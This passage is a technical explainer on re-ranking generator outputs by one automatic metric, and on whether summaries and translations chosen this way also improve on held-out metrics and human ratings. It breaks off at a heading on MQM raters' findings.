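# Selecting a generator's outputs by one automatic metric, and whether other measures of quality improve too

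## Choosing one output from many by an automatic score

Re-ranking is a way to get better outputs from a text or image generator without retraining it, at the expense of extra computing time. The generator produces several outputs for one input, an automatic metric scores each of them, and the system keeps the one with the best score. Developers use the method for translations, summaries, images and chatbot answers, where it is usually called best-of-n. The metric used to choose the output is called the target metric, and its score is almost certain to improve. Researchers check whether quality also improves by other measures, using human ratings and held-out metrics, which are automatic scores that play no part in the choice. An improvement on these other measures is called transfer.

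### Where the candidates come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and so gives only one output, which makes it the usual baseline. Beam search follows several probable beginnings at once and can return all the finished versions. Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs give different texts. Most image generators similarly vary their outputs by starting each picture from fresh random noise.

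The outputs for one input form the candidate pool, and how a developer fills it affects how well the selected output scores. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, tried several sources of candidates for English–German translation. Beam search tends to return near-copies of one sentence. Plain sampling gives more variety, but the translations selected from its samples mostly scored below ordinary beam search. Nucleus sampling, which rules out improbable tokens before each draw, did much better. A pool can also combine outputs from several generators. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, had seven models translate 3,277 documents under up to five prompts, which gave up to 26 candidates per document.

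### Scoring the pool

Write x for the input, C for the pool and M for the target metric. Re-ranking returns

y* = argmax M(x, y), over all y in C

which is simply the candidate y with the highest score (or the lowest, if the metric counts errors).

An imaginary news item reads, "Harwick councillors voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane library in March and save £90,000 a year. Residents will appeal." An editor summarises it as "Harwick council will close the Mill Lane library in March to save money." A generator produces four candidate summaries, including its greedy output, A. One metric, support, is the share of a candidate's claims that the article supports. The other, overlap, is the share of the editor's 13 words that appear in the candidate.

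| Candidate | Support | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A. Harwick council will close the Mill Lane library in May to save money. | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| B. Harwick councillors voted on Tuesday. | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| C. The Mill Lane library will close in March after a unanimous vote. | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| D. Residents of Harwick won their appeal to save the Mill Lane library. | 0.00 | 0.54 |

When support is the target metric, re-ranking selects B. Support rises from 0.67 to 1.00, but overlap falls from 0.92 to 0.08, and B doesn't mention that a library is closing. When overlap is the target, re-ranking keeps A, which gives the wrong month. No metric could have selected a summary that is both accurate and informative, because the pool doesn't contain one.

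Overlap is a reference-based metric that compares the output with a human-written answer. Support is reference-free because it is computed from only the article and the summary. In everyday use, no human-written answer is available, so direct re-ranking requires a reference-free metric.

The oldest reference-based metrics count shared wording. ROUGE, the standard one for summaries, measures how much of the reference's wording recurs in the summary. BLEU, from translation, measures how many of the output's word sequences occur in the reference, and chrF compares sequences of characters instead of words. All three give a low score to a good paraphrase. COMET and MetricX are learned translation metrics, neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Only some versions use a reference. Scoring a translation without one is called quality estimation (QE), and CometKiwi is the QE member of the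 COMET family. MetricX predicts an amount of error from 0 to 25, so lower is better, while CometKiwi scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

Factual-consistency scores resemble support in the toy example. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, describe two common designs. One uses a model to check whether the source text entails the summary. The other answers the same questions from the source and from the summary, then compares the answers. They also warn that researchers define consistency differently (one definition excludes personal and social statements, for instance), so two scores with the same label can differ for the same summary even if both work as intended.

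For chatbots, the score usually comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to give any answer a single number. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model given written instructions to grade an output. The organizers of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, used two such judges in 2025 (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*).

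### QE re-ranking and MBR decoding

Translation researchers mostly choose in one of two ways. QE re-ranking puts a quality-estimation score in the place of M:

y* = argmax QE(x, y), over all y in C

A pool of N candidates takes N evaluations, so the cost grows linearly.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding makes a reference-based metric usable when there is no reference, by letting the other candidates stand in for one. If u(y, y′) is the metric's score for candidate y with y′ as the reference, the rule is

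y* = argmax [1/(N−1)] Σ u(y, y′), over all y in C, summing over every other candidate y′

MBR decoding is based on the idea that samples reflect which outputs are plausible under the generator, so the candidate closest to all the others is the safest choice. Each candidate must be compared with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of N. For 128 candidates, MBR decoding needs 16,256 comparisons, while QE re-ranking needs 128 evaluations. Fernandes and colleagues therefore also tested a two-stage version that needs less computation, in which re-ranking first narrows the pool and MBR decoding picks from the remaining candidates.

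In the library example, MBR decoding picks the summary with the highest average word overlap with the other three. That is A, which scores 0.46, ahead of D at 0.36, C at 0.29 and B at 0.05. D is entirely false but comes second because it shares so much wording with the other summaries.

Generating the candidates also takes computation, and the benefit varies by input. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) drew 1,024 translations per sentence and found that about 60% of sentences had achieved nearly all of their possible gain by the 128th translation.

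### How people rate translations

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the more laborious of the two main protocols. In the version from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators read each segment in the context of its document, highlight the errors, and label each one with a severity and a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology. A major error adds 5 points to the segment's score, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to annotate scores 25. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst. A segment with one major and two minor errors scores 7.

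Rankings depend a good deal on who does the rating. In the Chinese–English part of that study, the earlier crowd-worker ratings had put one human translation last of nine entries, but professionals using MQM put it second of ten, behind another human translation.

Error Span Annotation, or ESA, is quicker. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) ask the rater to mark errors as major or minor, without sorting them into categories, and then to score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the marked errors still in view. In one of their examples, the German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used the verb for entering data rather than the one for entering a place, and the rater gave it 70. ESA also avoids a problem with MQM, whose penalty doubles if the same flawed text appears twice. On 13 sets of English–German translations, ESA put 94.9% of the pairs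 of sets in the same order as the original MQM campaign had, the same share as a fresh round of MQM.

Rankings are more stable than raw numbers, though. The original MQM raters marked 3.37 errors per segment and the new MQM raters 0.53, on the same translations. Scores from different campaigns are therefore hard to compare, and a fair test needs the same raters to judge both the baseline and the selected output. A recent variant, contrastive ESA, shows raters several translations of the same text on one screen. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, found that showing three at a time cut annotation time from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds per segment. Two raters still differed by 17 points on average over the same translation, so single ratings are much less reliable than averages over many segments. Even the averages depend somewhat on the protocol. *Refined Assessment for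 Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that different protocols rank the same systems in different orders.

### Baseline against selected output

The basic experiment is the same for every kind of output. For each input, researchers compare a baseline output with a selected one, using the target metric, held-out metrics and, if they can afford them, human raters. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) reports all three comparisons for translation, with greedy decoding as the baseline and pools of 128 samples. The same rater scored every version of a given passage, so a rater's harshness affected the baseline as well as the selected outputs.

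The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues measure improvement over a single random sample. Nobody expects such a sample to beat greedy decoding or beam search, so a gain over it will tend to look larger than a gain over the output a user would otherwise have received.

A rise on the target metric alone is no evidence of better quality. Suppose the metric is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with the text. On average, a single output scores 0.5, the best of four scores 0.8, and the best of 128 scores more than 0.99, yet the chosen texts are no better. Kovacs and colleagues make the same point about QE re-ranking, which by definition scores best on its own metric. MBR decoding doesn't guarantee this, because it measures closeness to the other candidates rather than to a human reference. Still, in their tests, the outputs that MBR decoding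 chose with a given reference-based metric always scored best on that metric.

Held-out metrics are a better check than the selection metric, but only if they differ enough from it. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system's outputs and to evaluate them. Many translation metrics have similar architectures and were trained on similar human ratings, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Scores on a held-out metric from the same family can then rise because of the same mistakes that raised scores on the selection metric.

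A drop in a held-out metric can also be misleading. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) ran MBR decoding with BLEURT, a learned metric. The selected translations scored lower on BLEU than ordinary beam-search output, but human raters scored them significantly higher. This result is the best reason to pay for human ratings when automatic scores disagree. WMT has also moved toward human evaluation. In 2025, its organizers warned that their preliminary automatic ranking might favor systems that re-rank. For 2026, they planned to publish no such ranking and to have people evaluate nearly every submission (WMT, 2026).

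Selection can only return an output that the generator produced, which limits the damage a bad metric can do. Training a generator to score well has no such limit. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained towards BLEURT produced absurd translations with high scores. Restricting the outputs does not limit how misleading the scores can be, however. Pombal and colleagues compared MBR decoding with using a metric to filter a model's training data, a milder way of influencing the model, and found that MBR decoding distorted the scores more.

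A pool can contain very bad candidates. When Kanojia and colleagues re-ranked their 26-candidate pools with two QE metrics, a language checker flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected documents as in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms involving Indonesian, but most of the others were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. For Kazakh, 54 of 198 documents were flagged. Adding an MBR-style comparison among the top three candidates only reduced the total to 87, because several candidates in the same wrong language score well against one another.

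A penalty for the wrong language removed the flagged cases, but differences in ordinary translation quality remained hard to detect. On human-rated translations from the year before, the QE metrics agreed with people about which of two translations was better only 56 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Human raters then scored the final selection. Selected translations from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within two ESA points of the strongest systems in the competition, while those from a smaller, translation-specialized model fell 14 to 17 points short. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also supplied candidates to the pools, scored almost the same on both groups of documents, so the loss came from the choice of candidate and not from harder texts.

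## News summaries re-ranked for factual consistency and relevance

Summaries are a useful test of whether selecting for one metric improves others, because they can go wrong in separate ways. A summary can misreport the article, or it can be accurate but leave out the main news, like candidate B in the library example. In *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking*, Pernes, Mendes and Martins (2022) built a re-ranker for each of several target metrics and scored its choices on the other metrics too. Selecting for one metric usually improved the rest. Human judges saw a smaller benefit, and on one of the two datasets they saw hardly any in accuracy or relevance.

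The first dataset, CNN/DailyMail, pairs news stories with summaries that can be three or more sentences long. The second, XSum, pairs each BBC story with a one-sentence summary. XSum summaries reword their articles more heavily and contain more hallucinations, meaning information that the article doesn't support. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) avoided XSum in *Faithful or Extractive?* because earlier researchers had found hallucinations in almost 77% of its human-written reference summaries.

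### How the metrics score a summary

The main target metrics were the CTC scores, which Deng, Tan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Compression, Transduction, and Creation*. These scores depend on an alignment between two texts. For texts a and b, align(a → b) gives each token of a a number from 0 to 1, which expresses how confident the aligner is that b supports the information in that token. With x for the article, y for the candidate and r for the reference, the two scores are

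consistency(x, y) = mean(align(y → x))

relevance(x, y, r) = mean(align(r → y)) × mean(align(y → x))

Consistency is reference-free. Relevance multiplies it by the share of the reference that the candidate covers, so a summary needs both to score well.

In the library example, suppose that a perfect aligner gives 1 to every supported word and 0 to any other. Candidate A has the wrong month, but consistency is averaged over words, so one unsupported word in 13 only lowers its score to 0.92. The article supports every word of candidate B, so B scores 1 and would be selected on consistency alone, even though it is nearly empty. B covers almost nothing in the reference, so its relevance is only 0.08, compared with 0.85 for A.

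Real aligners are imperfect. Deng and colleagues trained one version on summaries in which a language model had filled gaps without seeing the article. They labelled the words it added as unsupported and the words of paraphrased summaries as supported.

FactCC, which Pernes and colleagues used only for evaluation, is a classifier that Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) describe in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They trained it on sentences from news articles, keeping some intact or paraphrasing them by translating them into another language and back. They corrupted others by negating them or swapping names, numbers or pronouns. FactCC reached 74% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, on 503 machine-written summary sentences that the researchers labelled by hand. Guessing would give 50%.

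QuestEval (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) is a question-answering score that draws its questions from both the article and the summary and needs no reference summary.

### Training a re-ranker to imitate a metric

Relevance and ROUGE both need a reference, so Pernes and colleagues trained a model to predict, without one, how a metric would order the candidates. The model is a version of BERT, an early language model for analysing text. It takes the article and one candidate as input and returns a number E, called the energy, which is lower for better summaries.

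References are available during training, so the metric can sort the k candidates for each article from best to worst. A loss function named ListMLE then measures how well the energies reproduce that order. If E_i is the energy of the candidate that the metric ranks i-th, the model assigns the correct order the probability

P = Π [exp(−E_i) / Σ exp(−E_j)], with i running from 1 to k and j from i to k

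Each factor is the probability of picking the right candidate next from those that remain, and training minimizes −log P. Suppose three candidates, ranked from highest to lowest by the metric, have energies of −1, 0 and 1. The probability of the correct order is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, which gives a loss of 0.72. If the energies were reversed, the probability would be 0.02 and the loss 3.72. The loss uses only the metric's ranking, so the size of the gaps between candidates' scores has no effect.

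The pool held eight candidate summaries from BART, a 2020 language model, with a separate version trained for each dataset. The baseline was BART's usual beam-search output. The researchers forced the beams to differ for training but used ordinary beam search for testing, because extra variety made the pool worse. On development articles from CNN/DailyMail, a selector that always picked the candidate with the best combined consistency and relevance reached a consistency score of 96.56 with ordinary beams and 94.42 with mildly diversified beams.

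Imitation also saves time. The re-ranker scored 1,000 summaries in 23 seconds, while QuestEval took about 115 times as long, or roughly 44 minutes.

### Gains on the other metrics

The table shows results for CNN/DailyMail, with all scores multiplied by 100. Each row below the first shows a re-ranker that imitates a different target.

| Target of the re-ranker | Consistency | Relevance | FactCC | QuestEval | ROUGE-L |
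|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BART) | 95.01 | 61.75 | 55.68 | 43.28 | 40.52 |
| ROUGE-L | 95.01 | 62.16 | 54.95 | 43.60 | 41.75 |
| QuestEval | 95.71 | 62.48 | 59.23 | 44.27 | 40.94 |
| Relevance | 95.93 | 63.40 | 60.28 | 43.78 | 40.85 |
| Consistency + relevance | 96.15 | 63.32 | 61.67 | 43.79 | 40.69 |

Selecting for consistency plus relevance raised consistency from 95.01 to 96.15 and FactCC from 55.68 to 61.67. ROUGE-L rose only slightly, from 40.52 to 40.69. The FactCC gain is the strongest evidence that other measures improve too, because none of the re-rankers targeted FactCC. The rise in consistency after selection for relevance is weaker evidence, because consistency is one of the two factors in relevance.

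Pernes and colleagues also report ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which count shared words and word pairs. Including these, there are 46 comparisons with BART across the two datasets on metrics other than the target. The score rose in 42, stayed level in three and fell in one (FactCC, after selection for ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail). Many of the rises are small, and they aren't independent confirmations because related metrics tend to rise together. Still, the researchers had reason to suggest that the re-rankers had learned something about quality and were not just exploiting flaws in one metric.

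They then applied the same re-rankers, without further training, to summaries from another generator, PEGASUS. On CNN/DailyMail, scores rose in all 23 comparisons on metrics other than the one used for selection. On XSum, 11 rose, 11 fell and one stayed the same. Selecting for relevance lowered FactCC on XSum from 24.10 to 22.57, and selecting for QuestEval lowered it to 22.94. Only the ROUGE-L re-ranker raised FactCC, to 26.04, but it lowered relevance from 53.32 to 51.87. The paper marks significance only for the best score on each metric, so it is unclear whether the fall to 22.57 is due to chance.

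XSum's references may explain part of that fall. Candidates get higher relevance scores for covering the reference, even when they repeat a hallucination in it. A re-ranker trained on such scores could learn to favour plausible but unsupported detail. FactCC's errors could also contribute. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), FactCC can't correctly classify heavily reworded summaries, which are common in XSum.

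### Choosing directly by the metric

Consistency and QuestEval don't need a reference summary, so Pernes and colleagues also used each to choose summaries directly. On CNN/DailyMail, choosing by consistency raised that score to 96.69, higher than with any trained re-ranker, and raised FactCC to 61.36. ROUGE-L fell to 40.29, slightly below plain BART. On XSum, the same method raised consistency from 83.18 to 87.64, FactCC from 26.28 to 27.61 and ROUGE-L from 34.48 to 34.76.

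Choosing summaries directly by QuestEval on CNN/DailyMail gave the best QuestEval score, as expected, at 45.74 against 44.27 for the re-ranker trained to imitate it. Surprisingly, the re-ranker scored higher on all six other metrics. It may have learned only the consistent patterns in QuestEval's scores, which would make it less likely to repeat QuestEval's errors on particular summaries. The re-ranker had no such clear advantage on XSum.

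When the researchers increased the number of candidates from four to 32, each re-ranker improved on its own metric, although the one for ROUGE-L improved only marginally. Every other system's ROUGE-L score fell as the number of candidates grew. This included BART without any re-ranking, so selection can't be the only cause of the decline.

### What the human judges preferred

For the human study, Pernes and colleagues had two linguistics specialists compare summaries of 30 articles from each dataset. The specialists compared the summaries in pairs on factual consistency, relevance and fluency, without knowing which system had written them. Each article had three summaries: BART's usual output, the BART candidate that the re-ranker for consistency plus relevance chose, and one from CLIFF, a summarizer trained to separate consistent from inconsistent summaries.

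Two judges and 30 articles give 60 judgments per comparison. The published proportions correspond to these counts for the re-ranked summary:

| Dataset and opponent | Consistency: better / tie / worse | Relevance: better / tie / worse |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, BART | 8 / 48 / 4 | 18 / 31 / 11 |
| XSum, BART | 9 / 43 / 8 | 7 / 46 / 7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, CLIFF | 7 / 41 / 12 | 27 / 12 / 21 |
| XSum, CLIFF | 6 / 38 / 16 | 5 / 38 / 17 |

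On CNN/DailyMail, re-ranking improved on BART in factual consistency, relevance and also fluency, which no target metric measured. On XSum, the judges saw a clear gain only in fluency, where they preferred the re-ranked summary 18 times and BART's four times.

These counts are very small. The gain in consistency on CNN/DailyMail is eight preferences against four, and two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time. CLIFF's leads over the re-ranker on XSum, 16 to 6 and 17 to 5, are harder to attribute to chance, since equally good systems would produce splits at least that uneven about 5% and 2% of the time. Even those percentages are too low, because they treat the 60 judgments as independent when both judges read the same 30 pairs.

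CLIFF's lead on these 30 articles was surprising because the re-ranker beats CLIFF on both CTC scores across the full XSum test set. Pernes and colleagues checked whether the re-ranker had failed to improve its target scores on this sample, and found that it had not. CTC consistency was higher for the re-ranked summary than for CLIFF's in 22 of the 30 cases, with averages of 83.9 and 80.2, and CTC relevance was higher in 20. Either the sample was unrepresentative by chance, or the metric was giving higher scores to worse summaries.

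For three XSum articles, both judges found CLIFF's summary more consistent than the re-ranked one, which contained an obvious hallucination each time. CTC consistency still scored the re-ranked summary higher for two of the three. One of those two articles was about an Indian soldier whom rescuers had pulled from an avalanche and taken to hospital in a coma. The re-ranked summary, which reported that the army had declared him dead, scored 85.7, compared with 81.5 for CLIFF's summary, which described him as comatose.

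In another example, re-ranking replaced a correct summary with a wrong one. BART's usual summary reported a Portuguese law that would give citizenship to descendants of Jews "who fled the country". The re-ranker selected a version in which they "fled to Portugal", which reverses the history. The consistency score still rose from 86.8 to 93.1. Nearly every word of the false version has some support in the article, which may be why a score averaged over words did not reflect the error.

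On CNN/DailyMail, the mistakes were easier for the metric to detect. BART ended one boxing summary with an invitation to click for more boxing news, which it had learned to do from its training data. The re-ranker chose a candidate that had a sentence from the story instead, and the consistency score rose from 88.6 to 97.3. Pernes and colleagues concluded that re-ranking by these metrics needs care when summaries are highly reworded. That seems right, although 30 articles are too few to tell how often re-ranking does harm. *SummaReranker* (2022) trained its re-ranker on several metrics at once, and human raters on average picked the re-ranked summary as more faithful.

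### Selecting by textual entailment

An earlier experiment had run into similar trouble with a different kind of score. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used textual entailment models, which estimate the probability that one sentence follows from another. If N(d, s) is the probability that article sentence d entails summary sentence s, a summary S of n sentences scores

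σ(S) = (1/n) Σ max N(d, s), where the sum runs over the summary's sentences and the maximum over the article's

Each summary sentence thus needs support from only one article sentence, but the score drops if any summary sentence lacks it.

To test the score, Falke and colleagues had crowd workers check five candidate summaries for each of 200 CNN/DailyMail articles. For 107 articles, the candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries, so the choice mattered. The summarizer's top-ranked summary was incorrect for 42.1% of these articles. Selecting with a BERT-based entailment model cut the error rate to 28.0%, and two older models cut it to 39.3% and 38.3%. Two others raised it, one to slightly above the rate for random selection.

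The gain did not recur in a second test. The researchers took 100 new articles and re-ranked all 100 candidates for each with ESIM, the model that had reached 39.3%, because the BERT version wasn't yet available to them. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one for 11 articles and did the reverse for 14. That difference is too small to establish harm, but the test showed no sign of a benefit. The larger pool may have contributed, since it was much more likely to include an incorrect summary that ESIM scored highly.

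The models made some striking mistakes. One article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. One candidate sentence wrongly claimed that the house "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing", but all five models gave it at least a 96% probability of following from the article. Falke and colleagues suspected that the models relied on words shared by the article and the sentence.

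An entailment model that does well on general tests doesn't necessarily select summaries well either. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) tracked an entailment model during training. Its entailment accuracy rose steadily, while its accuracy at ranking summary sentences fluctuated. Re-ranking depends on within-pool correlation, which is how closely two scores agree on candidates for the same input. General entailment benchmarks don't measure this.

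### Factuality gained by copying

A summarizer can avoid most factual errors by copying the article word for word. Ladhak and colleagues asked how much of the progress on factuality came from such copying. They measured it by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the article. Systems with higher coverage tended to score higher on FactCC and two other automatic measures of factuality.

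Human ratings followed the same pattern. The researchers divided the training data into quarters by how much the reference summaries copied, and trained a separate BART model on each quarter. Crowd workers then judged whether the outputs were faithful to the articles. The table gives the results for Gigaword, a dataset where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence.

| System | Coverage (%) | Faithful (%) |
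|---|---|---|
| BART, quarter with least copying | 50.25 | 71.83 |
| BART, second quarter | 60.57 | 79.50 |
| BART, third quarter | 73.64 | 86.67 |
| BART, quarter with most copying | 86.94 | 89.17 |
| BART, all training data | 76.12 | 83.33 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 |

The first four rows form a control curve, which shows how faithful a system becomes through copying alone. Loss Truncation, a published method that discards hard-to-predict training examples, does no better than copying would. It scores almost four points higher than ordinary BART, but a straight line between the third and fourth rows gives about 87.8% at the same coverage.

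The selector in the last row is a re-ranker. Ladhak and colleagues gave it four candidates, one from each quarter's model, and retrained FactCC on their human judgments to score the candidates. The selector discards candidates that score below a threshold and keeps whichever remaining one copies least. It scored about 2.5 points above the curve. A hypothetical selector with access to the human judgments reached 98% at nearly the same coverage, so the pools contained much better choices than could be identified with the automatic score.

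This makes the CNN/DailyMail results of Pernes and colleagues harder to interpret, because they report no measure of copying. Some of the six-point gain in FactCC may have come from candidates that stay closer to the article's wording. The boxing summary fits this explanation, because its new sentence was almost a verbatim copy. A copied sentence is fine for a reader who only needs accuracy, but it isn't evidence that the re-ranker is better at recognizing an accurate paraphrase.

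Copying can also affect comparisons in the other direction, as BRIO shows. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, used ROUGE to change the generator itself instead of choosing among its outputs. They ranked BART's candidates by ROUGE and trained the model to give the better-ranked ones a higher probability. If ROUGE prefers candidate S_i to S_j, the added loss is

max(0, f(S_j) − f(S_i) + λ_ij)

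where f is the candidate's log-probability, adjusted for length, and λ_ij is a margin that grows with the distance between the two ranks.

Pernes and colleagues found that BRIO scored higher than BART on CNN/DailyMail in ROUGE-1 (47.97 against 43.64), but lower in FactCC (33.05 against 55.68) and CTC consistency (89.61 against 95.01). None of the re-rankers, which could choose only from BART's existing outputs, lowered these two consistency scores as much.

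Liu and colleagues argued that their model, BRIO, wasn't exploiting ROUGE's weaknesses, because training on ROUGE also raised BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, from 27.38 to 32.11. However, BERTScore also compares the summary with the reference, so neither metric checks the summary against the article. BRIO also rewords the article much more than BART does. About 24% of the word pairs in its summaries don't appear in the article, compared with 9% for BART and 49% for the human-written references. FactCC was trained on lightly edited article sentences, so some of the drop in FactCC score could be a penalty for rewording. Human raters would have to judge how much of the drop reflects real errors.

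### Consensus and language-model judges

Researchers have more recently tried to make the selection score less likely to favor inaccurate summaries. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) describes a case where a reference-free score led to a factually inconsistent summary. Its method adds a form of MBR decoding that uses a reference-based factuality metric to compare each candidate with additional summaries from the same model. Selecting summaries by both this consensus and a direct check against the article improved factuality in the experiments. Consensus should help more with errors that appear in only one or two candidates than with errors the generator makes repeatedly.

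A language model can also score the candidates. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), which is not limited to summaries, the model that wrote the candidate answers also scores them, either one at a time or side by side. Scoring N candidates M times each takes M × N calls to the model. Repeated scoring can average out random variation but can't remove a systematic bias, and *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) notes that language-model evaluators often favour their own output.

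The reliability of these judges on summaries depends on the model and the material. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they were often the best automatic measure of faithfulness, but it also cites a study of CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries in which they barely correlated with human ratings. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested judges on short summaries of hotel descriptions and reviews, and found that some models consistently marked too many errors and others too few. On dialogue summaries, *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) got the best agreement with people by having a model score each point of the summary separately and averaging the results. Using the lowest of those scores for the whole summary came second. That rule is attractive for re-ranking because true statements can't offset a false one.

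Human-annotated examples improve a judge further. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) gives the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. The judge then detects errors in a new summary substantially better than earlier automatic methods. This suits a benchmark with a fixed set of articles, but a system that summarizes new articles has no such annotations.

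Researchers can also use a language-model judge to check whether optimizing another metric has made the output worse. In *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), a team from TalTech, an Estonian university, trained a model to summarize these conversations, rewarding it with a score for matching the medical concepts in a reference. The model could have learned to stuff its notes with concepts. A separate language-model judge found that it hadn't, and classed only 0.08% of claims from the team's larger system as hallucinations. Across 21 competition entries, the concept score and the judge's faithfulness rating had a rank correlation of 0.91. The team cautioned that both scores ultimately come from language models and that agreement on individual notes may be weaker. Re-ranking depends on agreement at that level, because it compares candidate notes for a single conversation.

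## Translations chosen by a single metric and checked by human raters

Translation researchers have run larger human studies than Pernes and colleagues, who compared 30 summaries per dataset. In the most direct study, Kovacs and colleagues collected MQM ratings of 400 segments in each of six language pairs. Selecting translations by a single metric greatly improved the score on that metric and often improved related ones. But the raters did not generally find the selected translations better than greedy output, and in some language pairs they rated them significantly worse.

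### The same samples, chosen by one metric after another

The generator was Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model from late 2023. For each sentence in 14 language pairs, Kovacs and colleagues drew 128 samples and produced a greedy translation for comparison. They then selected translations from these samples with each of many metrics in turn, and scored every resulting set with all the metrics. Because the samples stayed the same, any difference between two selected sets comes from the metric used to select them.

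The table shows a small part of the results. XCOMET-XXL is a large learned metric from the COMET family, and COMET22 is an older and smaller one.

| Evaluation metric | Greedy decoding | Selected by MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.656 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| Sentence BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 |

Selecting translations by MetricX lowers the error it predicts by 58%. MetricX follows the MQM scale, so the drop of 0.92 points is equivalent to almost one fewer minor error per segment. The improvement seems to transfer to XCOMET-XXL, which rises by 3.2 points. COMET22 barely changes, and the two metrics that measure wording shared with a reference translation fall sharply, BLEU by almost a third.

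The split between learned metrics and word-overlap metrics also appears with other generators. Pombal and colleagues ran MBR decoding on pools of 20 translations from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialized for translation. These are their English–Chinese results:

| Selected by | chrF | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
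| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
| COMET-22 | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Selecting by either learned metric improved MetricX but lowered chrF and BLEU by three to six points. Selecting by a word-overlap metric changed very little, and MBR decoding with BLEU didn't raise BLEU itself. COMET-22 and BLEURT each fell slightly when the other was the target, but in the other three translation directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, every pair of learned metrics rose together.

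Selecting translations by COMET-22 moved its score and chrF in the same direction for about 63% of sentences. The averages diverged because COMET-22 rose and chrF fell for roughly a third of all sentences.

### Why word overlap falls

Greedy decoding and beam search favour the most common wording, which is also the most likely to match a reference. Learned metrics can give a high score to a less common phrase with the same meaning. In Freitag and colleagues' study of MBR decoding, the English–German translations that BLEURT selected were far less probable under the generator than beam-search output, with average log-probabilities of −24.4 and −11.5. Translations selected by BLEU were close to beam search, at −11.2.

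One of their German examples shows why the loss of overlap can be harmless. In the source, an outbreak came "mit Ansage", meaning that people could have seen it coming. One human translator wrote that it occurred "predictably" and another that it happened "on cue", while beam search produced the literal "with announcement". If the first human translation is the reference, the second and the beam-search output each share exactly two words with it, "the" and "outbreak", so counting shared words can't separate the good translation from the bad one.

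The same thing happens over a whole test set. In the English–German part of the study, a second human translation scored 31.5 BLEU against the reference, below beam search's 34.3, but professional translators gave it only 0.388 MQM error points per segment, compared with 2.030 for beam search. When the wording has changed a lot, a fall in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that the translation is worse.

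Sometimes, though, a fall in BLEU and chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) does reflect worse translations. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) used CometKiwi to choose among as many as 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. In English–Icelandic, BLEU and chrF++ dropped significantly for every model size except the largest, while all the learned metrics kept rising as the pool grew. The researchers read the translations and found text badly mixed with unrelated languages such as Chinese.

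In one Icelandic case, the single sample and the best of four were both close to gibberish. CometKiwi gave them low scores, 0.30 and 0.31, but re-ranking uses only the order of the candidates, so it still returned the one that scored 0.31. A minimum acceptable score might have excluded it.

### What the MQM raters found

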